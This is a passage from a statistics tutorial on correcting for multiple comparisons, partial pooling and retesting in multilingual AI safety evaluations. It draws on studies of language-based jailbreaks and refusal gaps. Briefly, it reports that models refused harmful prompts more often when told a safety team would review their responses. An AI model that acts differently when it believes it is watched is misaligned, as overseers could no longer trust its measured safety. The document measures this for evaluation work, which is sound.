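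With this correlation, the chance of at least one false positive in 40 tests is about 57% under a normal approximation, compared with 87% for independent tests. The average number of false positives is still two, so they are concentrated in fewer evaluations, with an average of 3.5 in each evaluation that has any. A report that a model is weaker in several languages at once may therefore reflect one unlucky set of English responses.

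Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures are valid however the tests depend on each other, but they are stricter than necessary when the tests are positively correlated. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers every form of dependence, but for 40 tests it divides the thresholds by about 4.3, and none of the five gaps on the list would pass at those stricter thresholds.

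Dunnett's method compares many groups with one control. It calculates how large the largest of the 40 standardised gaps would be by chance, given their correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 and large samples, a gap must exceed about 3.08 standard errors to be significant, compared with 3.23 under Bonferroni. The 3.08 cut-off is equivalent to a p-value threshold of about 0.0021, so two gaps on the list would pass. Using it instead of Bonferroni's reduces the number of prompts needed for 80% power by about 7%. The standard version of the method assumes normally distributed data with equal variances, which poorly describes conditions with five failures each.

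A permutation test gets the cut-off from the data instead. If all 41 conditions were equivalent, it wouldn't matter which response to a request was labelled "English" and which "Swahili". The evaluator shuffles the 41 labels within each request, recalculates the 40 gaps, and records the largest. After 10,000 shuffles, the cut-off is the value that only 5% of these largest gaps exceed. Shuffling within requests keeps the differences between easy and hard requests, and the 40 gaps in each shuffle share a baseline, as they do in the real data. *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints* (2016) describes a version that records the smallest p-value in each shuffle.

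*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* tested the smallest-p-value method, which uses permutations, on 48 ways of analysing the same medical data, with no true effect. Without correction, about 70% of datasets with 100 patients gave at least one false positive. The rate would have been 91% if the analyses had been independent. The smallest-p-value method held the rate at 5%, and Bonferroni was more conservative.

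Shuffling has two drawbacks for a safety grid. It assumes that there are no gaps between conditions, so if one language has collapsed, the shuffles spread its failures over the other conditions and the cut-off no longer fits them exactly. It also limits how small a p-value can be, since the minimum with N shuffles is 1/(N + 1), as Chandrahas notes. An evaluator who applies Bonferroni to 40 separate permutation tests therefore needs at least 799 shuffles per test before any result can pass.

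Resampling whole prompts avoids the assumption that there are no gaps. For each resample, the evaluator measures how many standard errors each gap has moved from its original estimate and keeps the largest movement. The evaluator then replaces 1.96 in every confidence interval with the value that only 5% of these largest movements exceed. This gives the intervals about a 95% chance of all containing the true gaps. Zhu and Wang plan to use intervals of this kind and to fix in advance which effects they cover. They will also run five overall tests, corrected together using Holm's method. To make a claim about a named language, they will require both a significant overall test and a qualifying interval.

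### Omnibus tests

An omnibus test checks whether there is any difference among the conditions, using one p-value for the whole grid. For refusals on shared prompts, the usual choice is Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions:

$$Q = \frac{(k-1)\left[k\sum_j G_j^2 - \left(\sum_j G_j\right)^2\right]}{k\sum_i L_i - \sum_i L_i^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of conditions, $G_j$ is the number of refusals in condition $j$, and $L_i$ is the number of conditions in which the model refuses prompt $i$. Prompts with the same label in every condition don't affect the result. If there are no true differences, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. This approximation may be inaccurate when few labels change, so Garg and colleagues checked it with 10,000 permutations. Both methods led to the same conclusion in all 48 of their tests.

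An omnibus test works well when many conditions have moderate gaps. Suppose ten of the 40 shifted conditions have a refusal rate of 90% and everything else is at 95%. With 100 separate prompts per condition, a chi-square test of all 41 rates would detect a difference nearly 90% of the time. A corrected test of any one of those gaps would detect it about 3% of the time. If only one condition has the 5-point gap, the omnibus test would detect a difference about one time in seven.

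Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends running an omnibus test first and corrected comparisons afterwards. In 2,000 simulated evaluations of four equally good models on 400 shared questions, the six uncorrected pairwise tests gave at least one false positive 19.2% of the time, compared with the 26% expected from independent tests. Bonferroni correction lowered the rate to 4.2%. The omnibus test, a repeated-measures analysis of variance, had a false positive rate of 5.2%.

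Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was borderline, because a different but equally reasonable statistical model gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

Comparisons that follow a significant omnibus test still need correction. A popular shortcut is to run uncorrected comparisons whenever the omnibus test is significant, but Lazic notes that this controls false positives adequately only for three groups. With 41 conditions, a collapse in one language could make the omnibus test significant and leave the other 39 comparisons unprotected against false positives.

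### The floor that rare failures set

With $d$ discordant pairs, the smallest p-value that the exact McNemar test can give is

$$2^{\,1-d}$$

which occurs when all the pairs go the same way. Ten pairs give 0.00195 and eleven give 0.00098, which is why Bonferroni for 40 tests requires at least eleven. One pair in the other direction raises the requirement to a split of 14 to 1, and two raise it to 17 to 2. With 100 prompts, these splits are gaps of 11, 13 and 15 points. A smaller gap cannot pass, however real it is.

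Other exact tests have similar lower limits on the p-value. *High-dimensional randomization-based inference capitalizing on classical design and modern computing* describes an experiment in which 17 people each received two treatments in random order. The smallest possible p-value was 1 in $2^{17}$, so with more than 6,553 outcomes, no result could have passed a Bonferroni correction.

Garg and colleagues also tested harmless requests, to see whether telling a model about a safety test makes it refuse too much. In Bengali, Gemma-3-27B refused nine harmless prompts only when the note about the test was present, and none only when it was absent. This 9-to-0 split gives a p-value of 0.0039, the lowest possible when nine pairs differ. Holm's correction for 24 tests raised it to 0.082, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

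A remedy that Tarone published in 1990 uses the floor to reduce the correction. A test that can never pass can never produce a false positive, so the evaluator doesn't have to correct for it. Zhu and Guo (2017), in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, state the rule as follows. Let $p_i^*$ be the smallest p-value that test $i$ could give. Find the smallest number $K$ for which at most $K$ tests have

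$$p_i^* \le \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

and then compare every p-value with $\alpha/K$ instead of $\alpha/m$.

Suppose that in the invented evaluation, 30 conditions have at most eight discordant pairs and the other ten have at least nine. Then $K$ is 10 and the threshold rises from 0.00125 to 0.005. Splits of 9 to 0 and 12 to 1 now pass. The evaluator can find $K$ from the total number of discordant pairs in each condition, without looking at the direction of any gap. *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) points out that the evaluator can find $K$ before collecting data when the smallest possible p-values depend only on the sample sizes.

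Under Tarone's rule, a gap that is not significant at the 5% level can be significant at a stricter level. Zhu and Guo's method avoids this defect and is never less powerful. For each observed p-value, it adds up, across all tests in the family, the probability of getting a p-value at least that small by chance. Bonferroni in effect assumes that this probability equals the observed p-value for every test, but it is often much lower, or zero, for tests with few discordant pairs.

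Zhu and Guo's method makes the Bengali result significant. Applied to the discordant counts that Garg and colleagues publish for their 24 tests on harmless prompts, it gives an adjusted p-value of about 0.03. The result isn't significant under Tarone's rule, because the unadjusted p-value of 0.0039 is above that rule's threshold of 0.0029. Since Zhu and Guo's method is valid under any dependence between the tests, it suits a grid of conditions with rare failures better than ordinary Bonferroni does.

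### Three gaps of about 5 points

In a safety study that Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026, what a reader can conclude depends on the choice of correction. They divided each harmful request into two parts. The request part is what the user wants the assistant to do, such as "write a script", and the operation part is the harmful content, such as exploiting a software vulnerability. They translated one part into Chinese or Spanish, left everything else in English, and compared how often a model refused when the request part was translated with how often it refused when the operation part was. Each comparison used the same 190 harmful behaviours, apart from a few for which a model returned no text.

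Before collecting the main data, they used a pilot study to fix a family of six tests. For each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, they would test the Spanish gap, the Chinese gap and the difference between those gaps. They recorded the plan in their own experiment files, not with an outside registry.

Three of the four gaps were about 5.3 points, with more refusals when the request part was translated. Their discordant pairs split 12 to 2, 13 to 3 and 12 to 2. The fourth gap, for DeepSeek in Chinese, was −0.5 points. The table shows the p-values for the three positive gaps under different corrections.

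| Gap | No correction | Holm, 6 tests | Holm, 46 tests | Benjamini-Hochberg, 46 tests | Holm, 6 tests, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Spanish | 0.013 | 0.065 | at least 0.41 | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| Gemini, Chinese | 0.021 | 0.065 | at least 0.41 | 0.0515 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek, Spanish | 0.013 | 0.065 | at least 0.41 | 0.037 | 0.025 |

All three are significant without correction, but none is significant after the planned Holm correction. Their adjusted p-values are all 0.065 because, under Holm's method, adjusted p-values cannot decrease as the raw p-values increase. The smallest raw p-value in the family belongs to another test, the difference between DeepSeek's Spanish and Chinese gaps. The next smallest is 0.013, which Holm's method multiplies by five to get 0.065. The other two adjusted values would be slightly lower, so the method raises them to 0.065.

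The family of 46 contains every test on refusals under the main judge, including comparisons between individual versions of the prompts. In this family, the three gaps are far from significant under Holm, but under Benjamini-Hochberg the two Spanish gaps are significant and the Chinese one narrowly misses significance. The 5.8-point difference between DeepSeek's two gaps remains significant under Holm in both families.

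A second model also judged every response, and with its labels the two Spanish gaps pass the planned six-test correction. Their unadjusted p-values correspond to splits of 12 to 1 and 11 to 1, so one or two discordant pairs changed the verdict. Both gaps also pass under the main judge when the outcome is unsafe compliance instead of refusal. Zhou and colleagues gave each combination of outcome and judge its own family, so the 5% limit applies to each family separately. An evaluator who could choose among these results afterwards would have several ways to report a significant gap.

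The study planned to measure refusal with the main judge and run six tests, so the fair reading is that the three gaps did not pass the corrected threshold. They are still some evidence of an effect, but weaker evidence than three independent results because they come from the same 190 behaviours. The study was also small for gaps of this size. If the true gap is 5 points and the reverse pairs are 2% of prompts, a single test with 190 prompts has about 63% power, and a Bonferroni correction for six tests lowers it to about 36%.

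After seeing these results, Zhou and colleagues added two more models. GPT-5.4-mini refused almost everything and had gaps below 2 points. Mistral Small 4 had a Spanish gap of 13.7 points, with an interval from 8.4 to 18.9 and discordant pairs split 28 to 2. The gap remained significant after a Holm correction for 12 tests across all four models, and was 12.1 points under the second judge's labels. They call this result exploratory because they chose the model late. But the unadjusted p-value is less than one in a million and would pass Bonferroni in a family of more than 57,000 tests, so no reasonable choice of family would change the conclusion.

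### Gaps that survive correction

*Mind the GAP* found larger effects. It measured how often six models avoided forbidden actions with software tools under a neutral system prompt, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. Comparing each pair of prompts for each model gave 18 planned tests. All 18 were significant at the 5% level, and 16 remained significant after Bonferroni correction, which lowered the threshold to 0.0028.

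The two gaps that failed the Bonferroni correction were between the neutral prompt and the one that encouraged tool use. The safe rate fell from 80% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.007) and from 30% to 25% for Kimi K2.5 (p = 0.017). Holm's procedure protects equally well against false positives and would have kept both results, because after 16 gaps have passed, its thresholds for the last two are 0.025 and 0.05.

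A bigger problem was that the test treated repeated runs of each prompt as independent, and correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix that. The study therefore repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen run per configuration, or about 84 responses in each condition, using 100 different random seeds. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons remained significant with every seed, including all six between the neutral prompt and the one that stressed safety. The other three had the smallest effects. This check was severe because it discarded most of the data, and it shows that the large effects of the safety prompt don't depend on the repeated runs.

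### The case against routine correction

Some statisticians think researchers correct too often. Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that the need for correction depends on the claim. Testing the claim that a model is less safe in at least one of 40 conditions requires correction, because a false positive on any of the 40 tests would appear to support it. The claim that the model is less safe in Swahili rests on one test, whose false positive rate is 5% however many other languages the evaluator tests. Correcting that test reduces power and, in Rubin's view, controls the error rate for a broader claim that the evaluator isn't making.

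The argument holds if the evaluator would have reported the Swahili result whatever it was. But reports on many-condition evaluations usually lead with the languages that had the largest gaps. If a language is chosen for its small p-value, its result is the most extreme of 40, and the smallest of 40 p-values will fall below 0.05 more often than not even if the model is equally safe in every language. A developer who had a specific reason to worry about Swahili, and said so beforehand, could fairly test it without correction.

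Medical researchers have a similar dispute about trials that compare several treatments with one control group. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that such trials should not have to correct when the treatments are distinct. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* discusses whether such a trial amounts to several separate trials run in parallel, and makes a case for controlling the false discovery rate. By the same reasoning, 40 teams that each tested one language would not have to correct for each other's work. But each team would have its own English sample, whereas one unlucky sample used as the baseline for all 40 languages can produce many false alarms at once.

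Lazic objects that families of tests are arbitrary. Researchers choose the tests to include, the error rate and the method, and no correction covers the analyses they tried and dropped. A plan made in advance addresses part of this objection. Zhou and colleagues' plan lets readers see which result was planned, but it doesn't show that six was the right number. Lazic would rather shrink the estimates than adjust the p-values, and Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, likewise recommend partial pooling.

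Correction can also hide a pattern that is clear in the pooled data. Garg and colleagues compared two notes that told models their responses were being logged, one of which added that a safety team would review them. Models refused harmful prompts more often with this addition in all 24 combinations of model and language. Eleven of the 24 increases were significant before Holm's correction, when chance alone would produce about one, and four were significant after it. The average increase was 4.6 points, with an interval from 3.6 to 5.7. A reader who counted only the corrected tests would conclude that the addition rarely matters. The average across combinations is the right evidence for a general effect, while the corrected tests show only which individual combinations have a clear effect.

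The most serious objection to correction in safety work is that it makes hazards easier to miss. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy*, drawing on the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, notes that correction can be counterproductive when a false negative carries a serious risk, and gives an airport metal detector as an example. False negatives often carry a serious risk in safety evaluations too. Suppose ten of the 40 conditions have a true gap of 5 points, with 100 separate prompts in each condition. On average, uncorrected tests would flag about 2.7 of those ten, along with 1.5 of the 30 conditions that have no gap. Bonferroni correction would almost never flag a condition with no gap, but it would find only about 0.3 of the ten that have one.

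The uncorrected list is more useful to a developer deciding where to look next, because retesting four flagged languages on new prompts is a much smaller problem than shipping a model that is weak in one of them. But even the uncorrected list misses about seven of the ten weak conditions, and finding most of those would require more prompts per condition.

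## Finding the worst condition and estimating all conditions together

Developers reading the results of an evaluation with many conditions often look first at the worst condition. Its observed failure rate tends to be higher than its true rate, because it ranked worst partly by chance. An evaluator can address this by estimating all the conditions together in one statistical model, which pulls extreme results toward the average, or by retesting the worst-looking conditions on new prompts.

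### The worst of 40 equally safe conditions

Suppose the true failure rate is 5% in all 40 shifted conditions, and each condition has its own 100 independent prompts. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one condition has at most $k$ failures, the probability that all 40 do is $F(k)^{40}$, which gives the distribution of the worst condition's failure count. On average, the worst condition has 10.2 failures and the best has 1.0. A chart of the results would typically run from about 1% to about 10%, although the model is equally safe in every condition.

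The bias grows with the number of conditions and shrinks with the number of prompts. With ten conditions instead of 40, the worst observed failure rate averages 8.6%. With 40 conditions of 500 prompts each, it averages about 7%. Using the same prompts in every condition also reduces the bias, because an unlucky set of prompts then raises every condition's failure rate. If the results of every pair of conditions have a correlation of 0.5, the worst of the 40 rates averages a little over 8%.

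An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for selecting the worst condition. The 95% Wilson interval for 10 failures in 100 runs is 5.5% to 17.4%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. With independent prompts, the worst condition has at least 10 failures in 68% of evaluations, so its interval misses the true rate that often.

Rankings are unreliable for the same reason. If one language has a true failure rate of 10% and the other 39 conditions have 5%, that language has more failures than any other condition only about 41% of the time.

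Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. Suppose a developer retrains the model on the worst language, which had 10 failures, and then tests the model on 100 new prompts in that language. If the true failure rate was 5% and retraining didn't change it, the new test would show fewer than 10 failures 97% of the time, and five or fewer 62% of the time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Reusing the original prompts reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because luck in the sampled responses also helped make that language look worst. A fair test runs the old and new versions of the model on the same new prompts.

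### What a published minimum can show

Some developers report a model's lowest safe rate across languages alongside its average. Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model that Cohere released in 2026, gives safe responses 91.1% of the time on average across ten languages and 87.0% in Arabic, the language with the lowest rate. The prompts come from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate the requests for *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*.

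If the true safe rate were 91.1% in all ten languages, the lowest observed rate would average about 88.6%, so chance could explain most of the gap between Tiny Aya's average and its minimum. The ten rates do vary more than chance alone would explain (p is about 0.001 if the labels are independent), so some languages are probably less safe than others. But Bengali and Javanese are both at 88%, and the data can't show whether one of them or the lowest-scoring language is the worst. The minimum makes a collapse in safety very unlikely in any of these ten languages, but it doesn't cover the other 60 or so languages in the model's training.

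A low minimum can come mostly from invalid responses rather than unsafe ones. Qwen3-4B, another small model, has a minimum of 1.6% on the same test, in Swahili, where 91% of its responses were invalid (irrelevant or incoherent) and 7% were unsafe. Confused responses can also raise a score if they are counted as safe. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* tested Tiny Aya Global on harmful prompts that mix languages. The model refused 66% of the prompts and gave confused responses to about 30%, so a benchmark with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would score it at 96%.

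Sometimes the worst language really is much worse than the others. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of the Bengali prompts, compared with an average of 5.96% for the nine languages other than English. If the true rate were 5.96% in all nine, the highest measured rate would be only about 8% on average.

Their preliminary study covered 30 languages with only 15 prompts in each. It supports the conclusion that unsafe answers are more common in low-resource languages as a group than in high-resource ones (about 55% versus 11%), but it can't rank individual languages. If all ten low-resource languages had a true rate of 55%, the worst would typically show about 75% and the best about 35% by chance.

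### Scores that count any failure

Another way to summarise many conditions is to count a prompt as failed if the model fails on it in at least one condition. This describes the risk from an attacker who can try every language. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer in at least one language to 27.3% of the prompts in MultiJail, more than four times the average rate.

The score depends heavily on the number of conditions. If the failure rate is $f$ in each of $k$ conditions and failures are independent, it is

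$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With a 5% failure rate, this gives 40% for ten conditions and 87% for 40. If the model fails on the same prompts in every condition, the score stays at 5% however many conditions there are. Real results lie between these extremes. For GPT-4, independent failures would have given about 43% instead of 27.3%, so failures in different languages fell on the same prompts more often than they would by chance.

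Adding a condition can raise the score but never lower it, so scores from suites of different sizes aren't comparable. GPT-4's score was 5.71% with only the three high-resource languages and 22.86% with only the three low-resource ones.

An evaluator with access to the labels can put two suites on the same scale by calculating the average score for a smaller number of conditions. If the model fails on prompt $i$ in $m_i$ of $M$ conditions, the expected score for $k$ conditions drawn at random is

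$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\binom{M-m_i}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts. A prompt that fails in two of 40 conditions counts as 0.44 of a failure in a suite of ten. This adjusts for the number of conditions but not their kind, so ten European languages and ten encodings would still measure different risks.

Repeated sampling also raises the any-failure score. If the model refuses 10% of prompts half the time and always refuses the rest, asking each prompt 40 times in English gives a score of almost 10%, twice the failure rate for a single response. An evaluator can measure how much the languages add by comparing the multilingual score with the score from the same number of English responses. Deng and colleagues limited failures due to random sampling by setting the temperature to zero.

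Selection biases the worst observed rate but not an any-failure score, as long as the score describes the exact suite and number of responses used. Each prompt has one label, so a Wilson interval works. For GPT-4's score of 27.3%, the interval is 22.7% to 32.5%.

### Partial pooling with a Beta-binomial model

Partial pooling estimates each condition's failure rate from its own data and the data from the other conditions. A simple version assumes that each condition's true rate $f_j$ comes from a common Beta distribution, and that the number of failures $y_j$ in $n_j$ prompts then follows a binomial distribution:

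$$f_j \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa\mu,\;\kappa(1-\mu)\big), \qquad y_j \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n_j, f_j)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average failure rate across conditions and $\kappa$ describes how similar the conditions are. A large $\kappa$ means that their true rates lie close together. The estimate for one condition is

$$\hat f_j = \frac{y_j+\kappa\mu}{n_j+\kappa} = \frac{n_j}{n_j+\kappa}\cdot\frac{y_j}{n_j} + \frac{\kappa}{n_j+\kappa}\cdot\mu$$

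This is a weighted average of the observed rate and the overall rate. The prior has the same effect as adding $\kappa$ extra prompts with a failure rate of $\mu$.

Suppose a language has 10 failures in 100 prompts, and the prior is centred on 5%, with the weight of 10 failures in 200 prompts. The estimate is then 20 failures in 300, or 6.7%, with a 95% interval from about 4.1% to 9.7%. A language with no failures in 100 prompts gets an estimate of 3.3%. A language with 100 failures in 1,000 prompts has the same observed rate as the first, but its estimate is 9.2% because its own data count for more.

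Pooling can change the ranking when sample sizes differ. A language with 3 failures in 20 prompts (15%) looks worse than one with 12 in 100 (12%). After pooling with the same prior, the estimates are 5.9% for the first and 7.3% for the second.

The evaluator usually estimates $\mu$ and $\kappa$ from the data. If the 40 observed rates vary no more than chance predicts, the model pulls every estimate close to the average. A prior worth 200 prompts implies that true rates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The observed rates would then have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, compared with 2.2 from chance alone. Forty conditions are barely enough to tell 2.7 from 2.2, so $\kappa$ is uncertain. A full Bayesian analysis gives $\kappa$ its own prior and averages over the plausible values.

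The prior on $\kappa$ affects how much the estimates are pooled. Bowyer and colleagues use a model of this form for exam questions grouped by reading passage. Their prior for the concentration, which corresponds to $\kappa$, has a mean of 1, so each group's estimate borrows about as much information from the others as a single question would provide. An evaluator who used the same prior for 40 languages would get very little pooling unless the data strongly favoured more.

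English usually should not be pooled with the other languages. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so there is little reason to treat it as one more draw from the distribution of languages. Including it would also pull the gaps toward zero.

### Adding prompts and language groups

The Beta-binomial model ignores the fact that all conditions share the same requests. A logistic model can include this. For prompt $i$ in language $j$, which belongs to language group $k(j)$, the failure probability is

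$$\ln\frac{f_{ij}}{1-f_{ij}} = \alpha + a_i + b_j + g_{k(j)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall level, $a_i$ is the effect of the prompt, $b_j$ the effect of the language and $g_{k(j)}$ the effect of its group, such as low-resource languages. Each kind of effect has its own normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the model estimates the three standard deviations from the data. On this scale, adding 0.75 raises a failure rate from 5% to 10%. To get a language's overall failure rate, the evaluator averages the fitted probabilities over the prompts.

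Including prompt effects keeps the advantage of pairing. Mandujano Reyes first fitted exam results with a statistical model that had effects for subjects but not for individual questions. The standard error for the difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding question effects reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

With group effects, the model pulls each language's estimate toward the average for its group. Suppose low-resource languages average a 12% failure rate and high-resource ones 3%, and each group's prior counts as much as 200 prompts. A language with 10 failures in 100 prompts then gets an estimate of 11.3% if it is low-resource and 5.3% if it is high-resource.

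When failures are rare, models like this can give wrong estimates without an obvious warning. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the software estimated exactly zero variation between clusters, although the simulated data contained some. In a safety evaluation, the same error would give every language in a group the same estimate. NIST found that well-specified mixed models of this kind give similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and measure uncertainty more efficiently, but rely on more assumptions, only some of which the evaluator can check.

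The UK AI Security Institute has published software for such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tests of capability, not refusals. In one example, AI models attempted each of the 165 agent tasks in GAIA about ten times. They tended to succeed on every attempt at a task or on none. An ordinary binomial model describes this pattern poorly, so the analysis gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. Refusals often have a similar pattern.

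*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. In a test of AI agents, as the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimate of the effect of extra reasoning varied only a quarter as much as the estimate from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. Hierarchical models are still rare in AI evaluation.

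### Whether pooling replaces correction

Gelman and colleagues argue that a model of this kind usually makes a separate correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary. Partial pooling moves the estimates toward each other, which makes large differences less likely to appear by chance, whereas Bonferroni's method leaves the estimates unchanged and widens their intervals. They also reject the usual target of correction because they doubt that true differences are ever exactly zero, and they worry more about errors of sign and size (Type S and Type M).

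For two groups measured with equal precision, pooling multiplies the $z$ score of their difference (the difference divided by its standard error) by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_y^2/\sigma_\theta^2}}$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the standard error of each group's result and $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the true values. In the invented evaluation, with a standard error of 2.2 points and true rates that vary by 1.5 points, the factor is 0.58. The difference between two languages then needs a raw $z$ score of about 3.4 to pass the usual cut-off of 1.96, slightly more than the 3.23 that Bonferroni's method requires for 40 tests. If the true rates varied by 5 points, a raw score of 2.1 would be enough. Pooling is therefore strict when the conditions are similar and lenient when they clearly differ, whereas Bonferroni's threshold depends only on the number of tests.

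Gelman and colleagues tested the idea by simulating studies of a coaching programme in eight schools, where the true effects varied little compared with the noise. Without pooling or correction, 47% of the simulated studies had at least one significant difference between schools, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With a multilevel model, those figures were 5% and 89%. In a separate comparison of maths scores between US states, where true differences are large, the multilevel model supported more confident claims than a false discovery rate correction did.

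Gelman (2017) repeats the advice to analyse all comparisons in one model instead of picking out a few and adjusting their p-values. Luettgau and colleagues likewise say their models need no adjustment because they estimate everything at once. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies when an evaluation can end early, uses a hierarchical model in this way. For each part of the evaluation, it compares the full results with those up to the stopping point, then pools the differences to account for the number of comparisons.

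The argument depends on the model being right. In the eight-schools simulation, the true effects came from a normal distribution, as the model assumed. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) states that its results assume the prior and the data model are correct. Ogle (2019), writing for ecologists, notes that hierarchical Bayesian methods have no clear procedure for handling multiple comparisons, although partial pooling may reduce the problem.

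A model also can't correct for comparisons left out of it. If an evaluator tries three definitions of refusal and reports the one with the largest gaps, pooling across languages doesn't correct for that choice. Gelman later called it one of "life's horrible ironies" that he wrote the paper and then spent so much time worrying about multiple comparisons (quoted in *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations*, 2014).

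### When pooling hides an unsafe language

The main danger of pooling in safety work is that it makes one truly unsafe language look acceptable. With a prior centred on a 5% failure rate and given the weight of 200 prompts, a language with 30 failures in 100 prompts gets an estimated failure rate of 13.3%. The prior gives almost no probability to a true rate of 30%, so most of the failures are attributed to chance.

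Estimating $\kappa$ from the data reduces the problem, but it also means the model pulls every language's estimate less strongly toward the mean, including estimates that are high by chance. If the other 39 conditions have true rates of 5%, the one bad language makes the conditions look much more varied, and the prior carries only as much weight as about 33 prompts. The estimate for the bad language rises to 24%, but the estimate for a language that has 10 failures by chance also rises, from 6.7% to 8.9%.

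A prior with heavier tails handles both cases better. In the logistic model, the evaluator can replace the normal distribution of language effects with a Student $t$ distribution, which allows occasional extreme values. In the Beta-binomial model, a mixture prior has the same effect. The last column of the table uses a mixture in which each language's failure rate has a 95% chance of coming from the original prior and a 5% chance of being drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%.

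| Failures in 100 prompts | Estimate with the original prior | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| 30 | 13.3% | 30.4% |

With the mixture, the estimates for ordinary conditions barely change, but the extreme estimate is no longer pulled toward the others. The estimate for the condition with 15 failures depends most on the assumed 5% share, so the evaluator should try other values for that share.

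Grouping languages by resource level offers a different protection. If low-resource languages tend to be less safe, the model pulls the estimate for an unsafe low-resource language toward its group's average failure rate, which is already high. This doesn't help with a high-resource language that is unsafe for reasons specific to that language.

Evaluators can also catch a bad prior before they collect data, by simulating failure rates from it. In their first two examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that favours between-group standard deviations of around 0.1 or less on the logistic scale. They had hundreds or thousands of questions per group, enough to outweigh the prior. For languages centred on a 5% failure rate, a standard deviation of 0.1 implies that 95% of true rates lie between about 4.1% and 6.0%. If the evaluator fixed the standard deviation at 0.1, a language with 30 failures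 in 100 would get an estimate of about 6%.

After fitting the model, the evaluator can simulate thousands of new sets of 40 conditions from it and compare the worst result in each set with the real worst result. The original prior would almost never produce a condition with 30 failures, so the check would show that the model doesn't fit. Publishing the raw counts beside the pooled estimates also helps, because readers can then see which languages' estimates changed most.

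### Screening and then retesting

By collecting new data, an evaluator can settle questions that a prior can't. In the two-stage design suggested earlier, the evaluator screens all conditions, then runs new prompts in the flagged ones and in English. Estimating each gap from the new data alone avoids the selection bias, because luck in the screen doesn't affect the new responses.

The new prompts have to use different requests, because new responses to the old requests would retain any sampling error from the original selection. The new requests should also come from the same source and cover the same topics as the old ones. One way to ensure this is to prepare a single large set of English requests at the start, choose 100 at random for the screen, and translate the rest only into the flagged languages.

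Combining data from the two stages brings back some of the bias. Suppose a language with a true failure rate of 5% had 10 failures in the screen, and the retest uses 433 new prompts. The new data alone give 5% on average, while the combined data give 5.9%. A hierarchical model can use both stages, but its result again depends on the prior.

The amount of follow-up testing depends on how many conditions the screen flags. Suppose that in the invented evaluation, five languages have a true failure rate of 10% and the other 35 conditions have a rate of 5%. If the evaluator flags every condition with at least nine failures in 100, the screen flags each of the five languages 68% of the time and about two of the other conditions by chance. On average, it flags between five and six conditions in total.

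Detecting a 5-point gap takes 433 new prompts per condition, assuming a correction for six tests, 80% power and the same share of discordant pairs as in the earlier paired example. Testing five languages therefore takes about 2,200 new translations, or 5,200 including the original 3,000. Testing all 30 languages in one stage would take 17,800.

This comparison makes the two-stage design look better than it is, because a weak language has to pass both stages to be confirmed. The chance of that is 68% of 80%, or 54%. To match the single-stage design's 80% power, the evaluator can flag more conditions and use a larger retest.

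| Design | Conditions flagged, on average | New prompts per flagged condition | Total translations | Chance of confirming a weak language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, all conditions | – | – | 17,800 | 80% |
| Flag at 9 or more failures | 5.6 | 433 | 5,200 | 54% |
| Flag at 7 or more failures | 12.6 | 622 | 9,400 | 79% |

At roughly equal power, the two-stage design still needs only about half as many translations. It saves fewer translations when many languages are weak, because most of them then need the larger test. Retesting encodings and framings requires no translation, so the evaluator can flag them more freely.

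The evaluator should fix the flagging rule before the screen. The rule could flag the ten worst conditions or be based on the false discovery rate. When every condition has the same number of prompts, simple partial pooling doesn't change the order of the conditions, so a worst-ten rule flags the same ones with or without it. Pooling can change the order when sample sizes differ or the model includes language groups.

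Conditions that the screen doesn't flag haven't been shown to be safe. Under the stricter rule, the screen misses a language with a 10% failure rate 32% of the time, and one with a 15% failure rate about 3% of the time. Retesting a few randomly chosen unflagged languages gives a rough idea of what the screen missed. The report should include every retested condition, since publishing only the significant gaps would exaggerate them again.

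## Testing whether a condition is as safe as the baseline

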